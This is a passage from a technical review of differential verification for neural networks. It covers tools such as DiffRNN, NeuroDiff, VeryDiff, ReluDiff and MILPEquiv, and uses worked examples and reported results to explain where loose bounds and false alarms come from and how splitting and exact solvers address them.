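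DiffRNN is mainly meant for comparing recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their previous state back in with each new input. A difference therefore passes through the same weights at every step, much as it passes through the layers of a deep network. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, are harder to bound because they also multiply values that the network has computed. The difference between two such products depends on four variables, of which two are values and two are differences. DiffRNN searches for the extremes numerically, then checks the result with the solver dReal and widens the bound slightly until the check succeeds.

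Mohammadinejad and colleagues again truncated weights to 16 bits. They let either every input shift by 1% of its range or three inputs vary freely.

| Networks | DiffRNN: proved | General verifier: proved |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, sigmoid or tanh | 1,191 of 1,200 | 506 (CROWN) |
| Simple recurrent | 1,100 of 1,200 | Just over half (POPQORN) |
| LSTM, human activity data | 600 of 600 | 0 (POPQORN) |

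On LSTMs trained on MNIST, neither DiffRNN nor POPQORN proved anything. The difference intervals became loose after two time steps, so dReal also had larger regions to check. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report that DiffRNN gives tight bounds only for recurrent networks with one layer and up to 20 steps.

### Linear bounds for any slope

The two lines for ReLU are a special case of a rule that Banerjee, Xu and Singh developed for two runs of one network. If the slope of the activation function stays between m and M on the relevant range, the output difference is d multiplied by some number between m and M. For d in [l, u] with l negative and u positive, the upper line runs from ml at d = l to Mu at d = u, and the lower line runs from Ml to mu. Setting m = 0 and M = 1, as for ReLU, gives NeuroDiff's lines.

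When d can't change sign, the rule is even simpler. In the sigmoid example, the slope lies between 0.045 and 0.25 and d is positive, so the output difference lies between 0.045d and 0.25d. Numerically, this range is 0.023 to 0.25, slightly wider than DiffRNN's interval, but the next layer receives an expression that still depends on d.

Kern and colleagues extend this rule to a pair of networks with different activation functions. They study encrypted inference, in which a server runs a network on data that it can't read. The encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not ReLU, so engineers replace each activation function σ with a polynomial p. Here f' has the same weights as f, and the affine rule reduces to new D = W · D. All of the difference comes from the activations:

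p(n') − σ(n) = [p(n') − σ(n')] + [σ(n') − σ(n)]

The first bracket is the polynomial's error, which the tool has proved stays below a limit. The second is the difference that the slope rule already covers.

The proof matters because a polynomial is accurate only on the range it was fitted to, and outside that range it quickly diverges. Engineers usually estimate the range from sample data. Kern and colleagues searched for noise and small rotations that would push a network out of its estimated range, and for one image classifier they succeeded with 46.7% of the test images. Their own method computes ranges that hold over the full input space, which is much larger than a small box around one image, and then bounds the difference between the two networks over that space.

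They tested fully connected and convolutional networks with 64 to 10,300 neurons, in versions with ReLU and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The table gives the proved bound on the largest output difference for four of these. The bounds exclude the random noise from encryption, which they measured separately.

| Network | Neurons | Outputs of the GELU version on sample data | Bound with ReLU | Bound with GELU |
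|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 1,024 | −19 to 25 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 1,536 | −40 to 17 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR10 image classifier, convolutional | About 3,100 | −15 to 20 | 111.4 | 18.6 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, convolutional | 10,300 | 0 to 616 | 69.0 | 9.3 |

GELU does better mainly because a polynomial can follow a smooth curve more closely than a sharp corner. For the largest network, the bound with GELU is about 1.5% of the output range, which is tight enough to be useful. The bound for the CIFAR10 classifier is too loose to be useful, because it allows a score to move by more than half of its range. Size alone doesn't determine how tight the bound will be. Kern and colleagues also trained these networks with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the ranges narrow. They expect loose bounds on the deeper networks that modern image classifiers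 use.

The largest networks with changed weights in these experiments had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. NeuroDiff handled one with ReLUs, and DiffRNN handled one with sigmoids. Encrypted inference has been applied to much larger networks, and Kern and colleagues cite an implementation of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. None of the experiments with NeuroDiff, VeryDiff, DiffRNN or the encrypted networks included a transformer, the type of network used for such language models. Transformers multiply pairs of computed values in every attention layer, so bounding their differences raises the same four-variable problem that made LSTMs hard.

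## Where false alarms come from

Bounds become too wide, and cause false alarms, when they leave out relationships between values that hold in the real networks. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the main relationships.

### Four bounds on a difference of zero

Let the reference network be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x in [−1, 1]. The two terms come from two separate hidden neurons that happen to have the same weight, and a verifier treats them like any other two neurons. The modified network has a weight of 1.1 in both places:

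f'(x) = ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(1.1x)

In this invented example, both networks output 0 for every x, so they are ε-equivalent for any tolerance above zero. The bounds below are hand calculations using each method's rules, and ±2.1 means the range [−2.1, 2.1].

| Method | Bound on f' − f | What the bound leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | ±2.1 | All neurons receive the same x |
| Separate zonotopes | ±1.05 | The relaxation errors of different neurons are linked |
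| Interval differences | ±0.2 | The differences in both pairs depend on the same x |
| Linear difference bounds | ±0.1 | The relaxation errors of the two pairs are linked |
| True range | 0 | |

Separate intervals give each neuron of f the range [0, 1] and each neuron of f' the range [0, 1.1]. The output of f then lies in [−1, 1] and that of f' in [−1.1, 1.1], so the difference lies in [−2.1, 2.1]. A difference of 2.1 would require f' to output 1.1 while f outputs −1. No input can do this, because in each network one neuron would need x = 1 and the other would need x to be zero or less.

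Separate zonotopes keep x in the expressions. Each neuron of f becomes 0.5x + 0.25 plus an error term, and each neuron of f' becomes 0.55x + 0.275 plus an error term. Within each network, x and the constants cancel, which leaves

- for f: 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂
- for f': 0.275e₃ − 0.275e₄

In the zonotopes, the four error variables can vary independently, so the difference can reach 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.275 + 0.275 = 1.05. In the real networks, all four equal 2|x| − 1 at every x, so their terms cancel. The zonotopes omit this equality, both between the two neurons of one network and between each neuron and its counterpart in the other.

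Difference tracking bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart directly. In each pair, the ReLU inputs differ by d = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and both neurons are unstable. The tighter ReluDiff rule, which Paulsen and colleagues give in a footnote, keeps the difference within [−0.1, 0.1] after the ReLUs. Subtracting one pair's range from the other's then bounds the output difference by [−0.2, 0.2]. The rule in their printed algorithm widens each pair's range to [−0.1, 1.1], so the output bound becomes [−1.2, 1.2], which is looser than the bound from separate zonotopes.

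However, these intervals no longer contain x, so they allow one pair to differ by 0.1 while the other differs by −0.1, even though both differences depend on the same input. Linear difference bounds instead bound each pair's difference in terms of x, between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. The 0.05x terms then cancel, and the output bound is ±0.1. VeryDiff's difference zonotope gives the same result.

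The remaining 0.1 comes from the relaxation inside each pair. The true difference in each pair is 0.1 × ReLU(x), which is never negative, because d is negative only when both neurons are off. The relaxation allows negative differences because it uses only the range of d, not its connection to the neurons' inputs. Relaxing 0.1 × ReLU(x) directly would halve the final bound to ±0.05 but would not reduce it to 0, because the two pairs would still have separate error variables.

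NeuroDiff's named variables would not help here, because each pair would get its own variable and the two could not cancel.

### What makes the excess grow

In this example, the precision of difference tracking depends on how much the weights changed. Suppose f' has some other weight in place of 1.1. Both networks still output 0, but the bounds become:

| Method | Weight 1 (no change) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
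|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | ±2 | ±2.1 | ±2.5 | ±3 | ±5 |
| Separate zonotopes | ±1 | ±1.05 | ±1.25 | ±1.5 | ±2.5 |
| Interval differences | 0 | ±0.2 | ±1 | ±2 | ±4 |
| Linear difference bounds | 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±3 |

Difference tracking is exact when the weight has not changed, and the linear difference bound grows in proportion to the change. This bound is narrower than the bound from separate zonotopes until the weight reaches 3, where both are ±2, and wider after that.

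Teuber and colleagues tested how the size of weight changes affects the speedup from VeryDiff's difference zonotope, using small networks that distinguish two varieties of rice from seven measurements of each grain. They ran VeryDiff with and without the zonotope and compared running times on proofs that both versions completed. When the total absolute difference between the two networks' weights was below 20, the version with the zonotope was typically more than 100 times faster, and sometimes more than 1,000 times. The speedup was smaller for total differences above 100.

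The error grows with the number of unstable neurons because each unstable pair adds its own. Suppose the small network had 1,024 hidden neurons instead of two, half with an output weight of 1 and half with −1. The true difference would still be 0, but each pair would add 0.05 to the linear bound, making it ±51.2. Wide networks usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this growth. With output weights of 1/32 and −1/32, the bound would be ±1.6, still too wide for the tolerance of 1 in the MNIST experiments.

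A wider input region makes more neurons unstable. When Paulsen and Wang increased the shift in every pixel from 3 to 8 grey levels on the largest MNIST network, NeuroDiff's average bound after one pass grew by a factor of 6.5. If the difference between the networks were a linear function of the pixels, its range would have grown by a factor of only 2.7, the same as the width of the region. The paper doesn't give the true differences, so some of the extra growth may be real.

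Existing errors can grow with depth. Suppose two differences, r₁ and r₂, each lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and every later neuron is on throughout the region and has the same weights in both networks. One layer computes r₁ + r₂ and r₁ − r₂. The next computes half the sum and half the difference of those two values, which gives r₁ and r₂ again. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of [−0.2, 0.2] for both values after the first layer and the same bounds after the second, so the bounds on r₁ and r₂ have doubled even though their values haven't changed. Repeating this pair of layers ten times would make the bounds 1,024 times too wide.

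Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it in affine steps, where errors can still cancel, but not at unstable ReLUs.

Teuber and colleagues found that difference tracking helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two. They suspect that the wrapping effect is the cause, but note that the deeper networks also had larger total weight differences. They advise anyone who plans to verify equivalence to make a network wider rather than deeper. Widening a layer also introduces errors, as the example with 1,024 neurons shows, but errors from one layer only add up, while each further layer can multiply them.

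In their SimCert experiments, Li and colleagues saw a similar decline with depth. They looked for the largest radius within which 15 pixels could vary while two MNIST networks provably stayed close on 99.99% of inputs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average radius was 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.017 for one with four. The three-layer and four-layer networks were trained separately, so the true differences may also have been larger in the deeper one.

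Outward rounding inside the verifier also widens the bounds.

### When the pairs are wrong

Difference tracking also loses precision when it pairs neurons that do different work. In the earlier example of swapped neurons, the output weights changed too and accounted for half of the bound of ±4. A second invented example leaves them unchanged, so that the whole error comes from the pairing. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

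for x in [−1, 1], which equals |x|. Let f' be the same network with its two hidden neurons in the opposite order. The function has not changed, so the true difference is 0.

A tool that pairs neurons by position compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x). For the first pair, the difference before the ReLUs is d = −x − x = −2x, which lies in [−2, 2]. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so ReluDiff's tighter rule reduces the range to [−1, 1] after the ReLUs. The second pair gets the same range, so the two differences add up to a range of [−2, 2].

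Linear difference bounds also give ±2, as do separate intervals. The linear bounds put the first pair's difference between −x − 1 and −x + 1 and the second pair's between x − 1 and x + 1, and the x terms cancel when the two are added.

Using a separate zonotope for each network, without pairing neurons, gives a narrower bound. Each network's output becomes 0.5 plus two error terms of size 0.25, so it lies in [0, 1] and the difference between the two outputs lies in [-1, 1]. If the neurons were in the right order, d would be 0 in both pairs and every differential method would give a bound of exactly 0.

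Part of this problem is easy to fix. VeryDiff checks ε-equivalence using only the difference zonotope. It also computes a zonotope for each network, so it could subtract one from the other and keep the narrower of the two bounds, which would give ±1 here.

A better fix is to reorder the neurons of f' before the analysis. This doesn't change the function as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A tool could match neurons with similar incoming weights, one layer at a time. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff leave this reordering to the user.

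Rescaling causes a similar problem even if the neurons are in the right order. The functions ReLU(x) and 0.5 × ReLU(2x) are identical, but a tool that compares their neurons finds that the incoming weight has doubled and the outgoing weight has halved. For x in [−1, 1], ReluDiff's rules give a difference bound of [−1, 0.5], although the true difference is 0.

### Neurons that pruning removes

Zero padding replaces each pruned neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0. Paulsen and Wang described this in 2020. Teuber and colleagues credit the padding in VeryDiff to VeriPrune, a 2024 tool for pruned networks. SimCert also sets a removed neuron's output to 0, but keeps its original outgoing weights so that the change in those weights is zero.

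Li and colleagues overstate the difference when they present this as an advance over earlier differential verifiers, which they describe as "restricted to identical topologies". Once padding gives a pruned network the same shape as the original, an existing verifier such as NeuroDiff can compare the two. Li and colleagues themselves used NeuroDiff to compute worst-case results for their own pruned networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, the available VeriPrune program is bit-for-bit identical to ReluDiff.

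Padding makes the comparison possible, but it cannot make the removed neuron similar to its counterpart. Suppose a neuron with output a in f feeds the next layer through a weight w. After pruning, its counterpart outputs 0, so the affine rule gives a contribution of

w(0 − a) = −wa

Removing only the connection gives the same result, because the weight changes from w to 0. In both cases the difference is everything the neuron used to contribute, so the bound on the difference can be no better than the bound on a.

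Suppose pruning removes both hidden neurons in the first invented example. Then f' is 0 everywhere, as before. Separate zonotopes and VeryDiff both give ±0.5, so difference tracking gains nothing.

Pruning methods often remove small weights. Each removal changes a neuron's sum only slightly, but the bounds on these changes add up. Suppose a neuron loses 100 connections, half with a weight of 0.02 and half with −0.02, and each carries a value between 0 and 10. Each lost connection changes the sum by at most 0.2, but the interval bound on the total change is [−10, 10]. If the 100 values tend to rise and fall together, the positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

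SimCert reports worst-case results for an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, with 30 input pixels allowed to vary. With 1% of the network pruned, NeuroDiff could prove agreement to within 0.015 for pixel changes of up to 0.46. With 15% pruned, it could prove agreement only for pixel changes of up to 0.37, even though the tolerance was eight times as large, at 0.12. Larger true differences and looser bounds could both have contributed to the decrease.

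*MUC-G4* (2025) gives some evidence that quantization preserves the similarity between paired neurons better than pruning does. To verify a compressed network, the method reuses combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that a solver ruled out in a proof about the original network, and checks whether they are still impossible after compression. A relatively high share remained valid for quantized networks, which suggests that most neurons kept their on or off states. An acceptable share also remained valid after pruning, but the paper warns that pruning can make the neurons less similar and the search require more computation.

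### Retrained networks and students

Retraining can change every remaining weight, so it is a harder test for difference tracking than pruning alone. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from MNIST networks and trained them further to recover their accuracy. This produced four modified networks and 3,200 queries, with the same tolerance and kinds of input region as the tests without retraining.

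| VeryDiff on retrained MNIST networks | Proved | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difference tracking | 484 | 310 | 2,406 |
| Without difference tracking | 106 | 154 | 2,940 |

Difference tracking still produced more than four times as many proofs, and it was faster by a median factor of 5.1 on queries that both versions settled. Paired neurons therefore remain similar enough to be useful even after a network has lost up to half its weights and been retrained. But the gain was smaller than on the network that lost 5% of its neurons without retraining, where tracking raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352. Three quarters of the queries on retrained networks remained unresolved.

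The rice networks show a similar pattern for a different property, that both networks assign the same label wherever the reference network is confident. When Teuber and colleagues only pruned the networks, both versions of VeryDiff completed 199 proofs, and difference tracking added another 37. When they also retrained the networks, both versions completed 339 proofs, and tracking added 8. Retraining may not be the only reason tracking added less, because the retrained group included networks that had lost up to 90% of their neurons, while those in the other group had lost at most 50%.

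Retraining moves the weights further from the original, which loosens the difference bounds, but it can also bring the outputs closer again. Teuber and colleagues started with 2,400 queries on MNIST networks that had lost 5% of their neurons without retraining. Judging by their totals, 1,699 of these failed at the centre of the input region, before any search for a harder input. On the retrained networks, VeryDiff found only 310 counterexamples in 3,200 queries. The comparison is rough because the retrained networks had lost individual weights rather than whole neurons, but it suggests that retraining can reduce real disagreements even as it makes proofs harder.

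Two networks can also have similar neurons when neither is a compressed version of the other. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares a network with a "hyper-network", whose weights are ranges that cover several networks trained on slightly different data. The method bounds the differences between matching neurons and gives these bounds to a solver as extra constraints. Such constraints are valid for any pair of networks, but they shorten the search most when the bounds are narrow. They are narrow here because all the networks were trained with the same algorithm on nearly the same data.

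In student-teacher training, also called distillation, engineers train a new and usually smaller network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The student may have fewer layers, and nothing in its training makes its hidden neurons resemble the teacher's. Adding dummy neurons can make two layers the same width, but it doesn't show which neurons, if any, have the same function.

Teuber and colleagues list distillation (student-teacher training) among the uses of equivalence verification, but their method requires both networks to have the same number of layers. Li and colleagues leave distillation to future work. A product network can still be used to compare the two networks because it doesn't require matching their layers, but running a general verifier on it brings back the errors that difference tracking was meant to avoid.

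### False alarms and real disagreements

Published results rarely show whether a proof failed because of a loose bound or a real disagreement, but comparing tools on the same queries settles some cases.

The upgraded ReluDiff failed to prove 52 properties on the ACAS Xu networks with a tolerance of 0.01. NeuroDiff proved at least 47 of them, so those failures were due to loose bounds.

On the MNIST network with 5% of its neurons removed, α,β-CROWN found 48 more counterexamples than VeryDiff. A query that VeryDiff proved can't have a counterexample, so at least 48 of the 287 queries VeryDiff left open involve a real disagreement. Each of the other 239 could be a real disagreement or a false alarm.

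A spurious counterexample is only weak evidence that a property holds. Teuber and colleagues found this when they checked whether particle-jet networks, which have five classes, gave the same labels for inputs classified with high confidence. VeryDiff replaces the confidence threshold with the lead over each rival class that it implies, about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. This is exact for two classes, but with five, a lead of 2.2 over all four rivals guarantees a confidence of only 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69. The tool may therefore report a change of label at an input that the property excludes because its confidence is below 0.9. VeryDiff first returned such a spurious counterexample in 62 queries, and further search found a real one in 52 of them.

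A bug in a verifier can also produce a spurious counterexample. In 13 of Teuber and colleagues' queries, the verifier Marabou returned a counterexample although every other tool had proved equivalence. Teuber and colleagues reported these cases to Marabou's developers.

A real disagreement may be too small or too rare to matter. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the largest true difference is 0.051, the property is false and the proof should fail. Whether the extra 0.001 is harmful depends on how the network is used. For the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores span a range of 1, Paulsen and Wang considered a tolerance of 0.01 "much more useful" than 0.05. But a tighter tolerance makes both false alarms and real violations more likely.

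Rare disagreements are harder to find. Let f(x) = 0 and f'(x) = ReLU(100x − 99) for x in [0, 1], with a tolerance of 0.5. The networks agree exactly up to x = 0.99, and the difference then rises to 1 at x = 1. It exceeds the tolerance only when x is above 0.995, which is 0.5% of the region. A tool that tests 100 random inputs has a 61% chance of missing every violation.

Li and colleagues object that strict checks reject networks over rare disagreements. They are criticising the property being checked, not the verifier's accuracy. In the example, plain intervals already give the exact range of the difference, [0, 1], so neither tighter bounds nor splitting the region could produce a proof. An engineer willing to accept this network would have to raise the tolerance above 1, exclude the inputs near x = 1, or require agreement on only a share of the region.

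## Whether splitting and exact solvers remove the incompleteness

Researchers call a verifier "incomplete" for three reasons. Its bounds may be too loose, with no way to tighten them, which is why Paulsen and colleagues describe DeepPoly as "not a complete method". It may tighten its bounds by splitting the problem, but with no guarantee that the splitting will end. Or it may not support some kinds of modified network. According to *MUC-G4*, for example, earlier methods for reusing proofs after compression "struggle with structural changes" such as removed neurons.

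Incompleteness in the strict sense concerns only the problems a tool accepts, so a limit on which networks it accepts doesn't count. Zero padding or a product network can often get around such a limit. Loose bounds call for splitting, and whether that ends depends on what the tool splits.

### Choosing an input to split

ReluDiff splits a box by halving the range of one input. Paulsen and colleagues show with a small function that the choice of input matters:

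ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]

Interval arithmetic gives [5, 15] + [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [4, 17]. Halving the range of x₁ gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], which together still cover [4, 17]. The bounds don't improve because the neuron that depends on x₁ was already stable. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero makes the other two neurons stable. The two halves then give [5, 15] and [5, 16], which together cover exactly the true range, [5, 16].

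ReluDiff scores each input as the width of its range times an upper bound on how fast f' − f can change with that input. To find this bound, the tool works backwards from each network's output weights. A neuron that is on passes the gradient back unchanged, and one that is off sets it to zero. An unstable neuron could do either, so the tool widens the gradient's range to include zero. It then subtracts one network's gradient from the other's.

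In the paper's example, the ranges of x₁ and x₂ have widths 1.5 and 1. The gradient of f is 1.1 for x₁ and between −0.5 and 0 for x₂. ReluVal, which analyzes one network at a time, would give x₁ a score of 1.65 and x₂ a score of 0.5, so it would split x₁. ReluDiff uses the difference between the two networks' gradients, which is 0.1 for x₁ and up to 1 for x₂. Its scores are therefore 0.15 and 1, so it splits x₂.

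To choose which input to split, VeryDiff instead estimates how strongly each input affects the outputs of f and f', including through the errors at unstable neurons, and adds the two estimates. Teuber and colleagues found that this worked better than simpler rules, but they leave a closer comparison of splitting rules to future work. VeryDiff's rule can favour an input that changes both networks' outputs a lot but in the same way, which is the problem ReluDiff's rule was designed to avoid.

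### Does halving the inputs always end?

Paulsen and colleagues cite the ReluVal paper for the claim that a finite number of splits can make the interval analysis of a ReLU network "arbitrarily accurate". This seems to conflict with Teuber and colleagues' statement that VeryDiff has no completeness guarantee because it splits only along the input axes, halving one input's range at a time.

The following argument, which neither paper gives, reconciles them. It assumes exact arithmetic, networks with one output, and an input region that is a closed box. For every box, the tool computes a difference bound and runs both networks on at least one input from that box. Let m be the largest value of |f'(x) − f(x)| in the region, which exists because both networks are continuous and the region is a closed box.

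Suppose first that m is less than ε, so the property holds with slack ε − m. In a box with sides no longer than s, each neuron's input range is at most a constant times s wide, because an affine step widens ranges by a limited factor and a ReLU never widens them. An unstable neuron's input therefore stays close to zero throughout the box, and its relaxation adds little error. The computed bound on the size of the difference is then at most m + Ks, where K depends on the two networks but not on the box. Once Ks is smaller than the slack, every box passes and the search ends.

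Splitting works only if the range of every input keeps shrinking. ReluDiff's score helps, because an input that the tool has not split keeps its wide range while the scores of the others fall. The tool might still never split an input whose computed gradient difference is zero. Halving the widest range every so often would prevent this.

If m is greater than ε, the difference also exceeds ε at every input close enough to the worst one, because the networks are continuous. No box containing the worst input can pass, so the tool keeps halving until one box contains only violating inputs, and any input it tests there is a counterexample. The tool must take the undecided boxes in turn, since otherwise it might keep splitting one part of the region forever and never reach the violation.

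That leaves the case in which m equals ε exactly. For x in [0, 1] and ε = 1, let

f(x) = 0

f'(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(1/3 − x)

The difference reaches 1 at x = 1/3 and is smaller everywhere else. Since ε-equivalence requires a difference below 1, x = 1/3 is the only counterexample. Repeatedly halving [0, 1] never produces an endpoint or midpoint at 1/3, so a tool that tests only those points never finds it. The tool can't verify the box containing 1/3 either, because its upper bound on the difference there can't fall below 1, so it keeps splitting forever.

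Accepting a difference of exactly ε would solve this example, where the interval bound is exactly 1, but not every case. Adding ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 1/3) to f' leaves the function unchanged, but the two extra neurons keep the interval bound slightly above 1 on every box, however small, that has 1/3 in its interior.

Both papers are therefore right, because splitting can reduce the error below any positive number, but an exact tie requires an error of zero. For ε-equivalence this hardly matters, since a tie would be a coincidence and any small change to ε removes it. It matters more for top-1 equivalence, because two scores of f are equal at every point of a decision boundary. There is no slack at those points, so the argument gives no guarantee for a region that contains a boundary.

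In practice, tools also round their numbers. The rounding error does not vanish as the boxes shrink, so a tool cannot complete a proof when the slack is smaller than this error.

### The cost of cutting along the axes

A search that must end can still take far too long. Take two neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and subtract one from the other:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f'(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1.1x₁ − 1.1x₂) − ReLU(1.1x₁ − 1.1x₂)

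Both networks output 0 everywhere. All four neurons switch on or off along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so no cut parallel to an axis can separate their on and off regions. On a square of side s centred on the diagonal, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−s, s], so the inputs to the two neurons in each pair differ by at most 0.1s. Linear difference bounds then allow the networks' outputs to differ by up to 0.1s.

Proving ε-equivalence for ε = 0.001 requires squares with sides shorter than 0.01. The diagonal of the region [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] crosses about 200 squares of that size, or exactly 256 because halving can produce only certain sizes. The squares away from the diagonal cause no trouble, because every neuron is stable there and the terms cancel.

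| Tolerance ε | Squares on the diagonal, by halving | Cases when splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 2,048 | 2 |

If the tool instead splits the region into x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, it needs only two cases for any tolerance. In one, all four neurons are on and their linear expressions cancel, and in the other, they all output 0.

An MNIST network has 784 inputs, so halving each input's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10²³⁶. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff for control systems, which usually have few inputs, and leave open whether halving input ranges works well in other applications.

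### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

General verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou can split on the neurons instead. They pick an unstable neuron and separate the network inputs that give it a negative input from those that don't. In each case the neuron is linear, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier computes new bounds for both cases and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. This is called branch and bound.

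Branch and bound on neurons always ends in exact arithmetic. With k unstable neurons, it has at most 2ᵏ combinations of "on" and "off" to check, and within each one f' − f is a linear function on a region with flat sides. A linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, can find the exact maximum on that region. This also settles ties. In the example with x = 1/3, one split at that point leaves two linear pieces, and a linear program on either piece finds the difference of exactly 1.

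The limit of 2ᵏ can be far too large for checking every combination. Two ACAS Xu networks, for example, have 600 hidden neurons between them, which would allow about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. The method is practical only because a good bound can settle a case after a few splits, so the combinations within that case don't have to be checked separately.

The tool must also use each split when it bounds the remaining neurons. In the diagonal example, knowing that x₁ ≥ x₂ makes the other three neurons stable. A tool that ignored this could check 16 combinations. In compressed networks, paired neurons also rarely switch at exactly the same inputs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x) in f and ReLU(x − 0.01) in f'. After a split at x = 0, the neuron in f is stable, but its counterpart still switches at x = 0.01 and may need its own split.

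Choosing which neuron to split matters as much as choosing which input to split does in ReluDiff. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose the neuron using the spurious counterexample from a failed check. In their example, two unstable neurons matter equally to the output. Neuron A has inputs in [−2, 18] and neuron B has inputs in [−4, 4]. A rule that splits the neuron with the widest input interval would choose A. At the spurious counterexample, the input is 8 for A and 0 for B. The upper line of the relaxation is 1 above the true output for A and 2 above it for B, so splitting B removes twice as much of the error that produced the spurious counterexample. Li and colleagues built their rule into α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

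A tool can also save time by choosing the order in which it examines the cases. Zhang and colleagues start with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how many splits produced the case and how badly its bound fails. On 690 robustness problems, this made the search up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains come mainly when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first real counterexample, while a proof still has to cover every case.

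These improvements are to verifiers for a single network, though they could compare two networks combined into a product network. ReluDiff and VeryDiff do track differences, but they split only the inputs. Teuber and colleagues suggest adding difference tracking to a general verifier such as Marabou, which would combine narrow difference bounds with a splitting process that always ends.

### Exact encodings

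Another approach is to describe both networks exactly and give the description to a general-purpose solver. In a mixed-integer program, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, and some of those numbers must be whole. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) uses one variable b per neuron, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. Suppose a neuron has input z, between l and u, and output y. Four constraints then describe the ReLU:

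- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · b
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

If b = 0, the third constraint forces y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If b = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z. Every solution therefore matches the real neuron.

Such solvers usually start by letting b take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the four constraints into the triangle around the graph of ReLU. They then fix the b variables one at a time, which is again splitting on neurons. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version that uses one large constant M in place of separate bounds for each neuron. This version is valid but can be very loose. For z in [−1, 1], the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 at z = 0, but with limits of −100 and 100 it allows up to 50. Computing narrow bounds beforehand therefore helps an exact solver too.

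To compare two networks, the encoding uses the same input variables for both, and the solver maximises f' − f and then f − f'. The larger of the two maxima is the exact largest difference between the networks. It is also the smallest tolerance that would work, so it shows whether a particular ε is large enough.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) sets out when this kind of encoding is possible. Every layer must be piecewise linear, as convolutions, max-pooling and ResNet shortcut connections are, and the output property must consist of linear conditions, such as some score differing by at least ε. The two networks can have different numbers of layers, so the encoding also works for a teacher network and its student. Sigmoids and softmax are curved and would need approximations. QEBVerif has its own exact method for quantized networks.

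MILPEquiv (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) checks equivalence with a mixed-integer encoding. Teuber and colleagues ran it on the same 306 ACAS Xu queries as VeryDiff. MILPEquiv proved 16 and found counterexamples for 3, while VeryDiff, which has no completeness guarantee, settled 303. On the first 400 of their MNIST queries, MILPEquiv proved 7 and found counterexamples for 28.

NNEquiv, which Teuber and colleagues presented in 2021, extends path enumeration from one network to several. Path enumeration pushes a set of inputs through a network layer by layer. When a neuron could be either on or off, the method splits the set in two where the neuron switches and follows each part separately. By the output layer, each part has one fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so the network is linear on it. Once a part has a fixed pattern in both f and f', their difference is also linear, and a linear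 program can find its maximum.

In the comparison with VeryDiff, NNEquiv found counterexamples on MNIST but proved no equivalences. One plausible reason is that a proof has to cover every part of the input space, while a counterexample can come from any one part.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers work with logical formulas that contain arithmetic. A ReLU with input z and output y becomes the statement that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. The user adds the negation of the property, that the outputs differ by at least ε, and the solver checks whether any input satisfies the whole formula. If none does, the networks are ε-equivalent. Eleftheriadis and colleagues checked equivalence this way. Teuber and colleagues left SMT solving out of their comparison, saying α,β-CROWN performs better.

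A program that implements an exact algorithm can still give wrong answers. For Marabou's 13 spurious counterexamples, Teuber and colleagues mention only "a potential bug" in a footnote. They do not establish the cause, which could also be rounding inside the solver. Users can catch a spurious counterexample by running both networks on the reported input, but they have no such simple test for a wrong verdict of "equivalent".

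### Reusing a proof after compression

Exact methods are slow partly because they start again for every new network. *MUC-G4* avoids this by reusing parts of a proof about f. It proves that f' has a property f is already known to have, such as a score staying below a limit, but it does not prove that the two networks agree.

The method first verifies f with an SMT encoding. The solver explores a tree in which each branch assumes that some neuron is on or off. A branch closes when its assumptions contradict the rest of the formula, which includes the negation of the property. The method then removes every assumption that is not needed for the contradiction. This leaves a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of assumptions that would no longer contradict the formula if any one were removed. In the paper's example, a contradiction first seems to depend on three neurons being off, but one of them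 is enough.

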